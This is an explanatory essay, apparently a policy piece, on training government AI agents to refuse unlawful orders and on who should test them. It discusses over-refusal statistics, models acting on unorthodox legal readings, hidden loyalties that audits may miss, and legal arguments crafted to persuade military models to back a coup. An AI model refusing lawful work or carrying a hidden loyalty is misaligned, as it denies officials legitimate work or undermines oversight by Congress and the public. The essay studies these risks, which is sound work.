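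Someone still has to train the model to interpret the statute. The workshop report raises the question of whether the model should follow a law's wording or its purpose. Judges disagree about this, as those on the D.C. Circuit did over whether Anthropic had "manipulated" its product. A developer that chose one method for every government agent would greatly influence how the law worked in practice.

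### How often refusals would be right

A model that refuses unlawful orders will sometimes refuse lawful ones. Suppose an agency gives its models a million orders a year, of which ten are clearly unlawful. The models refuse 99 per cent of the unlawful orders and wrongly refuse 0.1 per cent of the lawful ones. These numbers are invented, but they show the difficulty:

- correct refusals: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
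- wrong refusals: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

About 99 per cent of refusals would be mistakes. Officers would learn to override them, and would probably override some of the correct ones too. For half of the refusals to be correct, the rate of wrong refusals would have to fall to about 0.001 per cent.

The agency could reduce mistakes by limiting refusals to a short list of grave acts that ordinary work rarely resembles, such as killing a political opponent, arresting legislators or altering election results. A short list would also avoid what legal scholars call perfect enforcement, in which automation applies every minor rule every time. The workshop participants noted that people resent such enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws.

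There should also be a way to override refusals, because some will be wrong in an emergency. However, if the official who gave the order can override the refusal alone, the refusal only delays the order. An override by someone outside that official's command would be safer, but that person would have to be available at any hour.

Models have become much better at legal reasoning. According to the workshop report, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams, while the later o3 earned several A+ grades. But an official with an unlawful plan may misrepresent the facts, a problem that doesn't arise in exam questions. Forethought also warns that a leader could use AI to write legal justifications that persuade the military's models to support a coup.

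O'Keefe and colleagues accept that current training methods cannot guarantee that AI agents will obey the law. They would therefore keep an agent out of sensitive government roles until someone has shown that it reliably follows the law, much as the FBI generally does not employ convicted felons. They think the most significant objection is that this requirement could slow the government's use of AI. A department that measures its success by how fast it deploys AI is unlikely to adopt such a test unless Congress requires it.

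### A clear case

O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a president who is losing the 2032 election. Her AI adviser can send orders directly to the armed forces through a system intended for crises in which nobody can reach the secretary of defense. She secretly uses it to order a team of AI agents that specialise in military hacking to assassinate her opponent.

The agents do not need to consult a court, because no reasonable reading of the law allows what they have been ordered to do. A refusal would be especially valuable because whoever gave the order might never be punished. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that a president has absolute immunity from prosecution for acts within the office's exclusive constitutional powers, and command of the armed forces is arguably one of those powers.

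The refusal still depends on the agents knowing what they are helping to do. The president could ask one agent for the senator's travel plans, ostensibly to protect him, and another to find security flaws in a car model he happens to use. Neither request is obviously unlawful. She could also give the agents a false name for the target and call him a terrorist.

Refusal is therefore not enough, and someone also needs to review logs across many agents and sessions. Forethought recommends reviewing logs alongside information about each user's role. It also suggests that AI systems alert independent parties if someone asks for help with a coup. In this example, the alert would have to go outside the executive branch, for instance to Congress, because the president commands everyone within the branch who might receive it.

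### A disputed case

The protest map is much harder. Suppose the agency's lawyers have approved it, no court has ruled on the practice, and the next protest is tomorrow. Warren says the Defense Department regularly acquires large commercial datasets that contain Americans' personal data, so this example is not far-fetched. A law-following model could take its answer from several sources:

- Its own reading of the law. This is quick, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a model might reach a radically unorthodox conclusion and act on it. If thousands of copies did so at once, they could disrupt the whole agency.
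- A prediction of how a court would rule. This ties the model to a human authority. But many rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to reach a court, partly because people who don't know they are on a secret map can't sue. The model would also have to ignore irrelevant ways to win, such as hiding evidence.
- The executive branch's own lawyers. The president has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. A model that always accepted this interpretation would never refuse anything the president's lawyers had approved. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require a model to refuse in such cases without intruding on the president's authority.
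- A panel of judges. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing district judges at random from around the country, so that no single judge could change how every government agent behaves. This has the best claim to be accountable, but the panel would probably not rule by tomorrow.

Whether a use is legal may also depend on intent. An agency might map a crowd to plan road closures or to punish the people who came, and could give the model the same request in both cases. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that legal concepts such as intent do not apply straightforwardly to AI systems themselves. As a working assumption, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a person who did the same thing would probably have broken the law.

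Nobody with proper authority can settle this case in time, so outright refusal would effectively let the developer decide it. Under a better rule, the model would record the legal doubt, refer it to a lawyer outside the agency, and meanwhile take only steps that can be undone, such as preserving the location data without identifying anyone. This would delay the agency by a day or two if the map turned out to be lawful, but that is less serious than showing officials a list of names they cannot then forget.

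### Who checks the government's models

Someone has to test whether a model refuses unlawful orders before anyone relies on it to do so. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the executive branch cannot be trusted to do all of this testing. Executive agencies have good reason to check whether a model is loyal to a foreign state or its developer, but much less reason to check whether it is loyal to the president or senior officials, because those are the people they work for.

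Developers may not resist such a loyalty either. They depend on the executive branch for contracts, security approvals and antitrust decisions, and the Commerce Department controls exports of the chips they use to train their models. Officials might not have to ask, since companies learn to anticipate what their regulators want. The foundation cites the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts about the pandemic. Two lower courts found this probably unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

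The foundation is arguing from incentives and does not claim to have found a model with such a loyalty. Its statement that every institution positioned to evaluate frontier models is in the executive branch is too broad, since UK AISI, METR and private companies also test them. But outside testers mostly study misuse and dangerous behaviour, and would not normally have access to a version on an American classified network.

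The foundation proposes that Congress create an evaluator within GAO or in a new body with similar independence. The evaluator would have legal authority to test both government models and the commercial ones that most offices use. It would check whether the models put the law and the Constitution above any official. It would report to Congress and publish what it could. Until then, independent researchers could start by testing commercial models, which congressional offices already use.

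### Secrecy, access and capture

An evaluator outside the executive branch would still depend on that branch for access to the classified networks it runs. The executive branch could delay a test or provide a different version of the model from the one it uses. The evaluator would need the model as installed, including any instructions or training the agency had added. A thorough audit would also require the weights and training data.

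Detailed results for a classified system would have to stay secret. The evaluator could still publish how many systems it had asked to test, how many it had tested and how often an agency had refused access, even if the reasons for refusal were not made public.

Moving the evaluator to Congress creates a new risk of capture. The leaders of Congress may not want an investigation if they belong to the president's party, or may want one that embarrasses the president if they belong to the opposition. The foundation warns that access for testing a model can become a way to shape its behaviour, and this applies to Congress as much as to the executive branch.

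As a safeguard, testers who swap names to check an AI system for loyalties could include presidents from both parties and a congressional leader. They could also report to both parties at the same time. Forethought similarly recommends sharing sensitive information about AI with several legislators from each major party. The executive branch would still do its own tests, since its military and intelligence staff know the most about foreign attacks.

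The foundation expects some developers to welcome an outside evaluator, because if an official wanted a hidden loyalty built into a system, the developers could say that the evaluator would detect it. Current audit methods can't reliably detect hidden loyalties, but the chance of detection might still deter an official who could lose their career over it.

### The July 2026 letter

Congress has struggled to learn even the contracts' terms. On 6 July, Warren wrote to Hegseth about the May agreements with eight AI companies. She complained that, despite her request in March, the department had disclosed almost nothing about them except that they allow "lawful operational use". She asked for answers by 20 July, unclassified as far as possible.

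She requested the full text of all eight agreements, including changes proposed during negotiations, and asked whether any company had been offered terms that Anthropic was not. She also asked:

- what safeguards the contracts contain on mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, and whether they allow incidental surveillance;
- whether the department uses AI to analyse bulk data about Americans or to choose Americans for surveillance;
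- whether AI helps to select military targets, and how the department checks that the information is accurate; and
- how the department tests competing models before choosing one for a task.

Warren also wrote to the chief executives of seven technology companies, according to MeriTalk's *Warren Seeks AI Contract Details From Pentagon, Tech Firms*. Neither the department nor the companies had published the agreements by then. It is unclear whether Hegseth replied.

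Warren is a critic of the administration, and she assumes in her letter that a lawful-use term leaves room for serious abuse. Her request for the text is reasonable whether or not she is right, because nobody outside the negotiations can judge the safeguards without seeing it. A letter from one senator does not compel an answer, but a committee could issue a subpoena, and Congress could make disclosure a condition of funding.

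In October a bipartisan group of senators proposed a more formal approach, a bill that would direct the secretary of defense to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The bill could help the department find problems with its suppliers, but it would do less about unlawful orders from the department's own leaders, because the secretary would write the requirements.
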